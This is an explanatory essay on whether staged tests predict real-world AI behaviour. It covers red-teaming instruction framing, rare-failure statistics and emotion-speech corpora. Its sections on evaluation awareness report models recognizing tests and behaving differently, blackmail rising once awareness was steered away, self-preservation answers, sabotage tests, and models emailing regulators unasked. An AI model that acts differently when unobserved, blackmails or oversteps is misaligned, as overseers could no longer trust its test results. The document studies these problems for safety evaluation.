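A simulation can also be right on average and wrong about individuals. Two people with quite different symptoms can get the same total score on a depression questionnaire. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared, question by question, the answers of simulated psychiatric patients and real respondents with the same total score. It found a difference in the pattern of answers that the distribution of total scores didn't show.

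Starting from real people's words solves only part of the problem. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) describes a test that takes Reddit posts by people seeking support, splits each post into pieces, and sends the pieces to a chatbot in order. The chatbot's replies don't affect what it is sent next, whereas a real user might go back to an earlier point or stop confiding after a cold answer.

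Comparisons with role-players also can't settle whether simulated users can stand in for real people. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) found both similarities and differences between simulated and human clients, but the human clients were people playing a role for trainee counselors.

Short simulated chats can miss what happens in long real ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 19 people whose logs contain about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the average was about 82, so some must have been extremely long. A simulated chat of a dozen turns would be similar in length to many of these conversations, but it would miss the ones in which a delusion had the most time to develop. *DelusionEval* (2026)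 instead uses histories from 18 users' real transcripts.

### Bullying by teenagers and by models

Tests of systems that detect bullying need examples of people being cruel, which some models tend to refuse to write. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compares "authentic" cyberbullying with conversations generated by GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3. The authentic set consists of ten WhatsApp conversations in which teenagers played assigned roles, such as bully, victim or supporter, in invented situations. Because these conversations are acted, the study provides little evidence of how closely either set resembles real bullying.

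The choice of model can change a test. About 9 in every 100 words from the teenage bullies were swear words, compared with 38 for Grok's bullies. Llama's bullies swore about as much as the teenagers, but their supporters swore less than half as much. GPT-4o toned down the bullying, and raters found cyberbullying in only two-thirds of the excerpts from its conversations. Grok's bullies would probably be too easy for a detector to catch, while GPT-4o's conversations would often contain nothing to detect.

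The models also rarely reproduced some of the ways teenagers respond to bullying. In the teenagers' role-play, 5.4% of messages from the victim's supporters were humorous, compared with 0.14% or less for all three models. Between 71% and 99% of the models' supporter messages defended someone or apologized, compared with 25% of the teenagers'.

Three researchers who read excerpts without knowing their source didn't reliably notice such distortions. Grok's bullies swore four times as much as the teenagers', but the researchers rated the behavior of Grok's characters as more plausible for their roles (4.71 against 4.51 out of 5). However, they found Grok's conversations slightly less realistic overall.

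### What testers are told to look for

A role-player's behavior also depends on the instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some named a particular danger, while others asked for any bad behavior. They also differed in whether they gave examples or definitions of harm or left these to the tester.

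To measure the effect, the researchers took instructions from five exercises with human testers and rewrote them for three types of harm at three levels of detail. They gave each of the 45 versions to the same attacking model, which wrote 100 prompts per version and refined them against five target models. A judge model then classified each of the roughly 20,800 usable replies as harmful or not.

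The most detailed instruction raised the attacker's success rate for psychological harm but lowered it for physical harm, compared with a general instruction. For psychological harm, the rate was 20.7% with a general instruction, 16.0% with a narrower one and 22.7% with one that named a specific harm. For physical harm, the rates were 14.6%, 13.1% and 12.5%. The most detailed version named only one harm of each type, such as instructions for making the poison ricin, so naming different harms might have changed the pattern.

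Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% versus 14.4%) and less often when they defined harm (15.1% versus 18.7%). This evidence is weaker because these features varied only between the five original texts, which also differed in other ways that could explain the results.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that what a red-teaming exercise covers is "largely a design decision". In their analysis, changing the type of harm in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Two companies that gave their red-teamers different instructions could therefore report different attack success rates for equally safe models.

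All the attackers in this experiment were language models, and people might respond differently to the same instructions. A human red-teamer can ignore a narrow brief and follow a hunch, as OpenAI's testers did when they said the GPT-4o update felt slightly off. But people can also treat an example as a hint about what the organizers want, and then the harms they find will partly reflect what the organizers expected.

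## Do models behave differently because a test looks staged?

A staged test can give the wrong failure rate for a chat model because the inputs differ from natural ones, as in the cases described so far, or because the model recognizes the test and changes its behavior. A fall detector can't recognize a test, because it has no information about why someone fell.

Suppose every actor in the advice line test calls from the company's own phone number, and the assistant can see it. If the assistant takes more care with calls from that number, it will do better in the test than in use, even if the company replaces the actors with recordings of real callers played from the same number. Reweighting wouldn't help, because the extra care lowers the failure rate on every type of call, so the company would have to hide the number.

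Developers treat evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognize a test, as a practical problem. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic explaining why it did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often said it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behavior to represent what it would do in a similar real situation.

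### Three measures of evaluation awareness

In June 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how often GPT-5.2 recognized tests. Williams and colleagues compared real ChatGPT conversations, replayed ones and a collection of traditional tests, using three measures:

- Evaluation detection: a separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads the whole transcript and decides whether it comes from real use or a test.
- Stated awareness: a monitor reads the model's private reasoning and checks whether it says explicitly that this is a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.
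- Metagaming: another monitor looks for reasoning about the oversight process, such as how someone will score the work.

The table gives the results for some of the tests. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend, and reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly.

| Transcripts | Labeled a test when asked | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
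|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

On each traditional test, the detector labeled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came mostly from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork. Since those conversations were natural, the detector seems to recognize inputs that look like exercises, whether or not they were staged.

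A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about tests while it works. The detector labeled almost every AIME transcript a test, but GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in only 1.46% of them. (The zeros for stated awareness on SWE-Bench and AIME are unsurprising, since neither is a test of alignment.)

The 26.80% for scheming also combines tests with very different rates. Almost all the cases of stated awareness came from one test of whether the model would sabotage safety research. That test supplied about 6,000 of the roughly 10,000 transcripts and had a rate of 43.68%. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the monitor found no stated awareness.

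Replayed conversations scored close to real ones on all three measures, but Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations to GPT-5.2. When replays are used to forecast how a new model will behave, an older model has written the earlier replies. This comparison doesn't show whether the new model would notice that.

### Awareness that a model does not state

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can miss awareness that the model doesn't put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for this awareness with probes, simple classifiers that work on a model's internal activity. For each of the six open-weight models studied, the best probe would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time when given one test prompt and one real WildChat prompt.

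However, at least 93.9% of each model's responses did not mention a test. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the response would mention one (the correlation was always below 0.19), so neither measure can replace the other.

Some apparent awareness of being tested is only recognition of a format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models to classify transcripts as tests or real use, then repeated the task with prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose. Llama 3.1 8B's performance fell from modestly above chance to chance, because it had been treating anything in a benchmark's format as a test.

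A model can recognize a test and change its behavior without mentioning the test in its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in test-like situations. When they removed every detected mention of testing from the reasoning, one model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. The researchers trained this behavior into the models, so the result doesn't show that it is common.

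A model's reasoning may also become less informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the best the company has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains.

### Changing only the apparent purpose

To find out whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, researchers have to keep the task the same and change what the model can infer about the task's purpose. Nayan and colleagues did this with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 35 open-weight models. They added different framings to each request and had a language model judge whether the answers complied.

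On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real, and to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the response. If the models simply behaved better in tests, these two framings should have had opposite effects. Both may have worked as a general warning to be careful.

Calling the situation hypothetical left average compliance almost unchanged, though it raised one model's rate by 30.1 points. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant effect. In a separate experiment with 2,587 pairs of prompts, a small DeepSeek model clearly refused 16.5% of tasks framed as real and 10.7% of the same tasks framed as hypothetical. But it complied about equally often (11.2% and 11.4%), because most of the refusals lost under the hypothetical framing became ambiguous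 answers.

Test scores can overstate how safely a model behaves in use, as Nayan and colleagues warn, but their averages don't show a general bias in that direction. The models complied slightly less when told that the situation was real than when told about a grader.

The wording of such prompts also matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) measured how often a marker of evaluation awareness appeared in a model's output. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect. The researchers point out that developers can also evaluate a deployed model, so the two statements aren't equivalent.

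### Removing the signs of recognition

Researchers can also steer a model, which means finding a pattern of internal activity associated with being in a test, then strengthening or weakening it while the model runs. This worked in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, where steering made a model trained to behave differently in tests act as if it were deployed.

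The clearest effect on a safety result comes from an Anthropic experiment described in the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*. The researchers removed 28 internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness from a model in a scenario where it could blackmail someone. Its stated awareness of being evaluated fell from 71% to 3%, and it used blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7.2%), compared with none before.

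That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the intervention might have had other effects on the model. In the same research, removing the ten most active patterns of this type at each point in a text ruined the model's multi-step reasoning. The 7.2% is also a rate for one invented scenario, not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail anyone in real use.

The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering against some internal features, including one for fake or suspicious content, greatly reduced how often the model said it was being tested and increased misaligned behavior.

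*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model to increase its evaluation awareness reduced its rate of self-preserving answers from 56.7% to 39.9%, but suppressing that awareness left the rate nearly unchanged. Only 0.8% of the model's unsteered answers contained words associated with testing, so there may have been little awareness to suppress.

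In these three cases, more awareness went with safer behavior, but the opposite can also happen. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when their actions seem to have no real consequences. The difference may depend on what kind of test a model thinks it is taking. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described a request in its reasoning as a test of its abilities rather than its limits. This is a correlation, and a model already inclined to comply might be more likely to describe the request as a test of ability.

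Testers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that a model is always somewhat less safe in use than in the test.

### Picking out the real transcript

Researchers often measure realism by showing a judge a real transcript and a staged one and asking which is real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the staged one. OpenAI's best simulation of coding sessions reached 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

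OpenAI gave its judge the shared opening of a session, followed by two endings in random order. Williams and colleagues alternately improved the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the final score did not come from an unusually weak judge. But both were based on GPT-5.4, which may be poor at detecting its own mistakes.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) worked on Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating whole test conversations. They had the testing model write four drafts of each message or tool result and revise each draft twice, using criticism from a copy of the model under test. That copy then chose the most realistic draft. The table shows the win rates and the change in a score for misaligned behavior.

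| Model under test | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, revised Petri | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

These win rates are not comparable with OpenAI's 49.5%. OpenAI's judge compared two endings of the same session, so the subject could not help it tell them apart. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their tests with unrelated real conversations, so a model could pick out the test by its unusual subject alone. To check this, they also built tests from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each test with the original session. Even then, the best single method had a win rate below 20% for both Claude models, so the subject was not the only clue.

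*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes a model's awareness of being tested that is caused by an unrealistic environment from awareness caused by the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind. The second may be unavoidable, because developers want to test high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. In the scenarios that *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examines, awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than how realistic the scenario was.

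Real transcripts can also look fake, so a 50% win rate isn't always the right target for a staged one. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore continues real sessions and compares each continuation's win rate with that of the session it came from. A third of the real transcripts used for comparison contain misbehavior, so that the judge can't treat misbehavior as a sign of a test.

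### Whether realism changes the result

The mixed results in the table are hard to attribute to models recognizing the tests, because the revisions also changed what happened in them. Much of GPT-5.5's misaligned behavior in the ordinary tests consisted of drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing. Those tests combined documented wrongdoing with a blunt order to stand down and no human to turn to. The revised tests didn't combine these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead.

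Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse in ordinary tests when the harm was explicit. In the revised tests, it more often went along with harm that was part of routine work or built up gradually. The models may have behaved differently because they were less aware of being tested, because the requests were different, or both.

A larger reported change in the other direction has the same problem. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite Gram, a similar tool for testing Gemini models. Its developers reduced measured sabotage to almost zero by making the environment more realistic and removing nudges to misbehave, but removing the nudges could explain much of that drop by itself.

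A test's win rate alone doesn't show how useful its results are. The re-enacted radio interviews had a high win rate but gave the wrong result, and Petri ranked models in almost the same order as real conversations did despite its low win rate.

To measure the effect of recognition, testers need to remove a cue without changing the task, then compare failure rates with and without it. The company with the advice line could give all its actors the same scripts and have half call from ordinary phones and half from the company's own number. If the assistant fails more often on the calls from ordinary phones, testing from the company's number makes the assistant look safer than it is.

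## When is a staged test the better instrument?

The company with the advice line can compare calls from two phone numbers only because its callers are actors, who can repeat the same call from a different phone. Real angry callers differ from calm ones in their words, background noise and reasons for calling, as well as their tone of voice. Feng and colleagues had software speak the same 520 requests in several emotions. Because the words stayed the same, they could attribute differences in the answers to the voice.

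Staging also protects people, because nobody gets hurt if the assistant gives an actor dangerous advice. To test how the assistant treats suicidal callers using natural calls, the company would have to connect those callers to an untested system and keep the recordings.

### What one failure proves

One reproducible failure shows that a system can fail, even if the input was staged. Kaur measures the strength of evidence by how much more likely a result is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a tester reproduces a harmful answer with a procedure that produces a false finding 1% of the time. That finding is up to 100 times as likely if the model can give the answer as if it can't. A test that finds no failure provides almost no evidence about whether the model can fail.

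A test that finds one failure proves that the model can fail, but it can also lower the estimate of how often it does. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model fails on 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and sees one failure in 520. The higher rate predicts about five failures and the lower one between two and three. Seeing exactly one is almost seven times as likely at the lower rate, which suggests that the lower rate is the right one.

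Showing that a failure is possible may not distinguish one model from another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

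Some of those answers may have been graded wrongly. A grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 10,000 safe answers. If most models will eventually fail on many requests, a developer also needs to know how often a model fails.

### Harms too rare for a natural sample

Natural samples are a poor way to find very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time, but a service with a billion conversations a day would have about 100 such failures every day.

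Their own search for new kinds of misbehavior covered about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. They assumed it would find anything that appeared at least ten times, but even so, it could rule out new kinds of misbehavior only at rates above about one in 35,000.

Grading errors make rare failures even harder to count. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when violations are rare, false alarms distort the estimate far more than missed cases do. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000 and real failures occur once in 10 million, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real failure. Researchers can subtract the expected false alarms only if they know the grader's false-alarm rate precisely. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 harmless conversations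 and find no false alarms.

A staged test that produces no failures has the same problem with sample size. The AdvBench set has 520 prompts. If a model passes them all, the upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence, is the rate p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.57%

This limit of about one failure in 174 prompts applies only to prompts like those in the test. If the true rate on such prompts is one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 520 prompts is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59%. The table gives Kaur's results for other rates and test sizes.

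| True failure rate | No failures in 520 prompts | In 2,100 | In 10,000 | In 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A set of this size is large enough to detect failures that occur on one prompt in 100, but not those that occur on one in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but many test sets contain variations on a few templates. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

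### Why a high attack success rate can mean little

Staging helps with rare harms when it makes an unsafe system much more likely to fail than a safe one. Kaur calls this difference discrimination. She measures it with q₁, the probability that a red-teaming campaign gets a harmful answer from an unsafe system, and q₀, the probability that it gets one from an acceptably safe system:

discrimination = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

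The result is in bits, and each bit doubles the strength of the evidence. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. It then does not succeed against 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, so an unsuccessful campaign is nine times as likely if the system is safe, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. With an ordinary test set, a tester would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get equally strong evidence that the failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000.

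An attack success rate on unsafe systems gives only q₁. If the campaign also succeeds against 90% of safe systems, its discrimination is zero, and neither success nor failure helps identify an unsafe system. If it succeeds against 85% of safe systems, five failed campaigns are 7.6 times as likely with a safe system as with an unsafe one, which is weaker evidence than the single failed campaign in the first case.

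How a study counts attempts can also produce a high success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that some studies count one attempt per request and others count the best of several. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 independent attempts.

Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and real values are hard to obtain. To estimate q₁, a tester needs a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red-teamers succeed against them. An expert who adapts each of 100 prompts to the previous answer has run only one trial. If the model under test behaves better because it detects the campaign, a failed campaign is weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

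### Attackers write their own prompts

If someone invents a story to get instructions for a weapon, the story is a natural input under the definitions used here, because they wrote it for their own purposes. A red-teamer who invents a similar story resembles this person more than a random ChatGPT user does.

Red-teamers and attackers may write different prompts, and small differences in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the most effective rewording. The best of 25 rewordings overstates the typical change, but an attacker can also keep trying until one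 works.

Jones and colleagues write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that automated searches for harmful prompts can also find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss others by searching among the wrong kinds of prompt. A tester may stop at the first answer that a grader marks as harmful, while an attacker needs instructions that work. Red-teaming is still a better way to study misuse than sampling ordinary conversations, but its success rate is not an estimate of how often real attackers succeed.

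### The case for actors

Emotion researchers have defended staging on similar grounds. Scherer and Bänziger argue in *On the use of actor portrayals in research on emotional expression* that real emotions are rare, brief and hard to record. Douglas-Cowie and colleagues' four-month search of television broadcasts supports this claim.

Bänziger and Scherer's alternative is the Geneva Multimodal Emotion Portrayals (GEMEP). *On the Acoustics of Emotion in Audio* describes it as 1,260 recordings of ten French-speaking actors expressing 18 emotions, including some that are easy to confuse, such as anger and irritation, or fear and anxiety. The actors speak two meaningless sentences and hold a vowel, so listeners can't infer the emotion from the words. To make the performances more spontaneous, a director helped each actor choose a personally relevant situation to remember or imagine, and nobody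 told the actors how to express the emotion.

Acted recordings let researchers control the words and recording conditions and include examples of every emotion they want to study. A safety tester could use a similar collection to find out which emotions an assistant handles badly, including emotions that would take years to collect from real calls.

Defenders of acting also point out that everyday expression is partly posed. *Show Me What You Got*, a study of how well people can pose facial expressions, describes expression as automatic, controlled or a mixture of both.

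Juslin and colleagues accept this point but not the conclusion that acted and everyday expressions are equivalent. They think actors' portrayals are mainly posed, while at least some everyday expressions are mainly spontaneous. *Faking It Isn't Making It* criticizes widely used photographs of posed faces as exaggerated and too alike to represent the variety of real expressions. For some of these photographs, researchers told people exactly how to move their faces, such as wrinkling their nose and letting their lips part to show disgust.

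This criticism applies less to GEMEP, whose actors were free to choose their own expressions. *Expression Authenticity*, a review of research on faces, reports that an expression's intensity depends more on how researchers produced it than on whether the person felt the emotion. Better staging might therefore reduce exaggeration, though the matched speech recordings described earlier still differed at equal intensity.

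Researchers can also lose variety when they select recordings. *On the Acoustics of Emotion in Audio* uses only 154 of the GEMEP recordings, chosen because people recognized the emotions in them well. This leaves out ambiguous expressions, much as Feng and colleagues' requirement of unanimous labels did.

### Oversampling risky inputs

Testers can combine some advantages of natural and staged inputs by oversampling risky cases from real use and reweighting the results. Each case's weight is its type's share of real use divided by that type's share of the sample.

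*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in 31,132 add-ons for AI agents. Only 11.5% contained scripts, but the researchers made these 40% of the sample they examined closely. To estimate the rate of flaws across all add-ons, each sampled add-on with a script should therefore count as 0.29 of a case (0.115/0.40), and each one without a script as 1.48 cases (0.885/0.60). If 30% of the first type and 10% of the second had a flaw, the unweighted rate would be 18% and the weighted rate 12.3%.

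Replaying conversations that a classifier has flagged as risky can make rare failures much easier to find. Suppose a service has 100 million stored conversations and the classifier flags one in 1,000. Testers replay all 100,000 flagged conversations to a new model and find ten failures, or one per 10 million stored conversations. A random sample of 100,000 would probably have contained none.

The method is less useful for ruling out failures. The classifier may have missed some risky conversations, so the testers also replay 100,000 that it didn't flag and find no failures. The 95% upper limit on this group's failure rate is about three in 100,000, which is 300 times the overall rate they found among the flagged conversations. Unless they trust the classifier, they can't say that failures are as rare as one in 10 million.

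Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future deployment simulations. They warn that it would still miss failures that depend on a new ability, such as using a new tool, if the old conversations don't lead the model to use it.

Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's answers rather than its inputs. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change:

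estimated probability of harm = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q(x) is the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach similar estimates, but testers need access to the model's internal workings to use it.

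*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) instead keeps the original model and draws more samples from partly written answers that seem likely to become harmful. It describes research on rare events in language models as at an early stage. Both methods estimate how a model responds to given prompts, so a developer still needs evidence about which prompts people send.

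### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A developer can also try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Jones and colleagues do this by measuring how close the model comes to failing on each prompt:

1. Estimate p, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each test prompt, even if p is tiny.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
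3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, where n is the number of prompts expected in use. This is the forecast for the riskiest prompt.

In one set of misuse tests, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of harm among 90,000 prompts. 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low.

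These results show that the line can predict what happens with more prompts of the same kind. The same language model wrote both the test prompts and the larger sets that represented real use, and most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when real users send different kinds of prompts.

Angell and colleagues used their own estimates of harm to make similar forecasts, which were accurate for prompts they had held back. But they randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into two groups. If they divided the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, nearly every request appeared in both groups, which would make the forecasts easier to get right.

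A later test on natural prompts was less favorable. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used 85,601 WildChat prompts labeled toxic in the dataset. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, each of the eleven models had deployment sizes at which the forecast was too low. At each model's worst size, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

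An offensive first word is a narrow measure of harm, and 44 prompts is a very small test. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts and five scores, including the length of the answer, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores. The method therefore doesn't always underestimate risk, but a developer can't assume that it will overestimate it.

Forecasts can be far too low when the test set happens to lack the riskiest kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum show this with a game in which users try to make a model reveal a password. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecast was then based only on the weaker attacks. A larger random sample would solve the problem in this game, but if a dangerous kind of prompt appears once in 10 million conversations,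 even a sample of a million will probably not include it. Someone would have to think of that kind of prompt and write it to test the model on it before release.

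## How should a test set be built so that its results carry over?

Testers will always have to stage some inputs, so they need test sets whose results they can check against real use. Researchers who collect emotional speech face a similar problem. In *Emotional Speech* (2003), Douglas-Cowie, Campbell, Cowie and Roach discuss four concerns in building such a collection: scope, naturalness, context and descriptors.

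Scope is the range of speakers, settings and emotional states in the collection. A collection of ten actors performing six strong emotions has a narrow scope, however many clips it contains. Naturalness is whether the emotion is acted or real, a difference described in earlier sections. Context includes the meaning of the words, the sentence's usual intonation, the speaker's face and gestures, and how a feeling grows or fades. Descriptors are the labels, and a single word such as "angry" describes a mild or mixed feeling poorly.

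In their earlier database, Douglas-Cowie and colleagues tried to preserve context by using audiovisual clips of 10 to 60 seconds, each showing a fairly self-contained episode, instead of single sentences. The same concerns apply to tests of chat models, since a set of one-line prompts that graders mark "safe" or "unsafe" provides almost no context and uses only two descriptors.

### Children and a disobedient robot

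The FAU Aibo Emotion Corpus, from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), contains elicited speech, meaning real reactions to a staged event. *The Hinterland of Emotions* (Steidl, Batliner and colleagues, 2009) describes how 51 German children aged 10 to 13 gave spoken commands to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The children thought it was responding to them, but a hidden operator made it perform a fixed sequence of actions, in which it sometimes disobeyed. Because the sequence was fixed, researchers can compare how different children reacted to the same events.

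The recordings contain about 8.9 hours of speech, excluding pauses. Five linguistics students labeled each of the 48,401 words as neutral or as one of ten other states. A majority heard 39,169 words (81%) as neutral and 84 as angry. For another 4,707 words, no three students agreed. The most common states after neutral were "emphatic" (2,528 words) and "motherese" (1,260), the tone people use with babies and pets. A researcher who hired actors to perform a standard list of emotions would probably not have asked for either one.

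Steidl's thesis, *Automatic Classification of Emotion-Related User States in Spontaneous Children's Speech* (2009), concludes that emotion-related states in real applications are mainly weak or mixed. This corpus supports that view, but it covers only one language, one age group, two schools and one task. FAU distributes all five students' labels for every word, so other researchers can decide how much agreement to require.

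### Keeping only the clear examples

Requiring more agreement among labelers can make a system look much better without improving it. *Tales of tuning* (Batliner, Steidl and colleagues, 2005) reported 59.2% accuracy for four classes of the children's speech. It listed several ways to raise such scores, including using only clear examples, or prototypes.

In *Patterns, Prototypes, Performance*, Seppi, Batliner and colleagues (2008) measured the effect on 4,543 short phrases labeled angry, emphatic, motherese or neutral. They defined agreement as the share of the students' word labels that matched the label of the whole phrase. Of the 25 word labels given to one five-word phrase, 11 were neutral, seven angry and seven emphatic. Their rules classified the phrase as emphatic, so its agreement was 7 out of 25, or 28%.

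The researchers then removed phrases that fell below various levels of agreement. The table shows how a classifier trained on the remaining phrases performed on similarly clear phrases and on all 4,543. The class average gives each of the four classes equal weight.

| Minimum agreement | Phrases left | Correct on clear phrases | Class average on clear phrases | Class average on all phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
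| None | 4,543 | 63.6% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 3,472 | 72.8% | 71.4% | 63.6% |
| 70% | 2,012 | 80.5% | 79.1% | 62.1% |
| 80% | 1,597 | 81.7% | 73.6% | 54.9% |
| 90% | 630 | 92.2% | 68.1% | 46.3% |
| 100% | 430 | 90.9% | 73.9% | 42.9% |

With a minimum agreement of 70%, the class average was 79.1% on clear phrases and 62.1% on all phrases. This 17-point gap is as large as some of the gaps between acted and natural speech described earlier, although neither test used acted speech. The bottom row corresponds to the unanimous labels that Feng and colleagues required for their synthesized requests.

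At 90% agreement, the classifier got 92.2% of clear phrases right, but its average across classes was only 68.1%. Few emphatic or motherese phrases remained, so the classifier could score well overall by recognizing neutral speech. Part of the decline in the last column comes from having less training data. Removing the least clear phrases from the training data slightly improved the results on all phrases, so this filtering can be reasonable in training even though it makes a test misleading.

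Steidl and colleagues instead used all 18,216 phrases in the corpus, as a product with an open microphone would have to. They trained a classifier on one school to distinguish negative states from everything else, then tested it on the other school. It was right 71.5% of the time, but always answering "not negative" would have been right 70.1% of the time. Its accuracy averaged over the two classes was 69.3%, compared with 50% for guessing, so it had learned something. It also did better on phrases that the labelers agreed on more.

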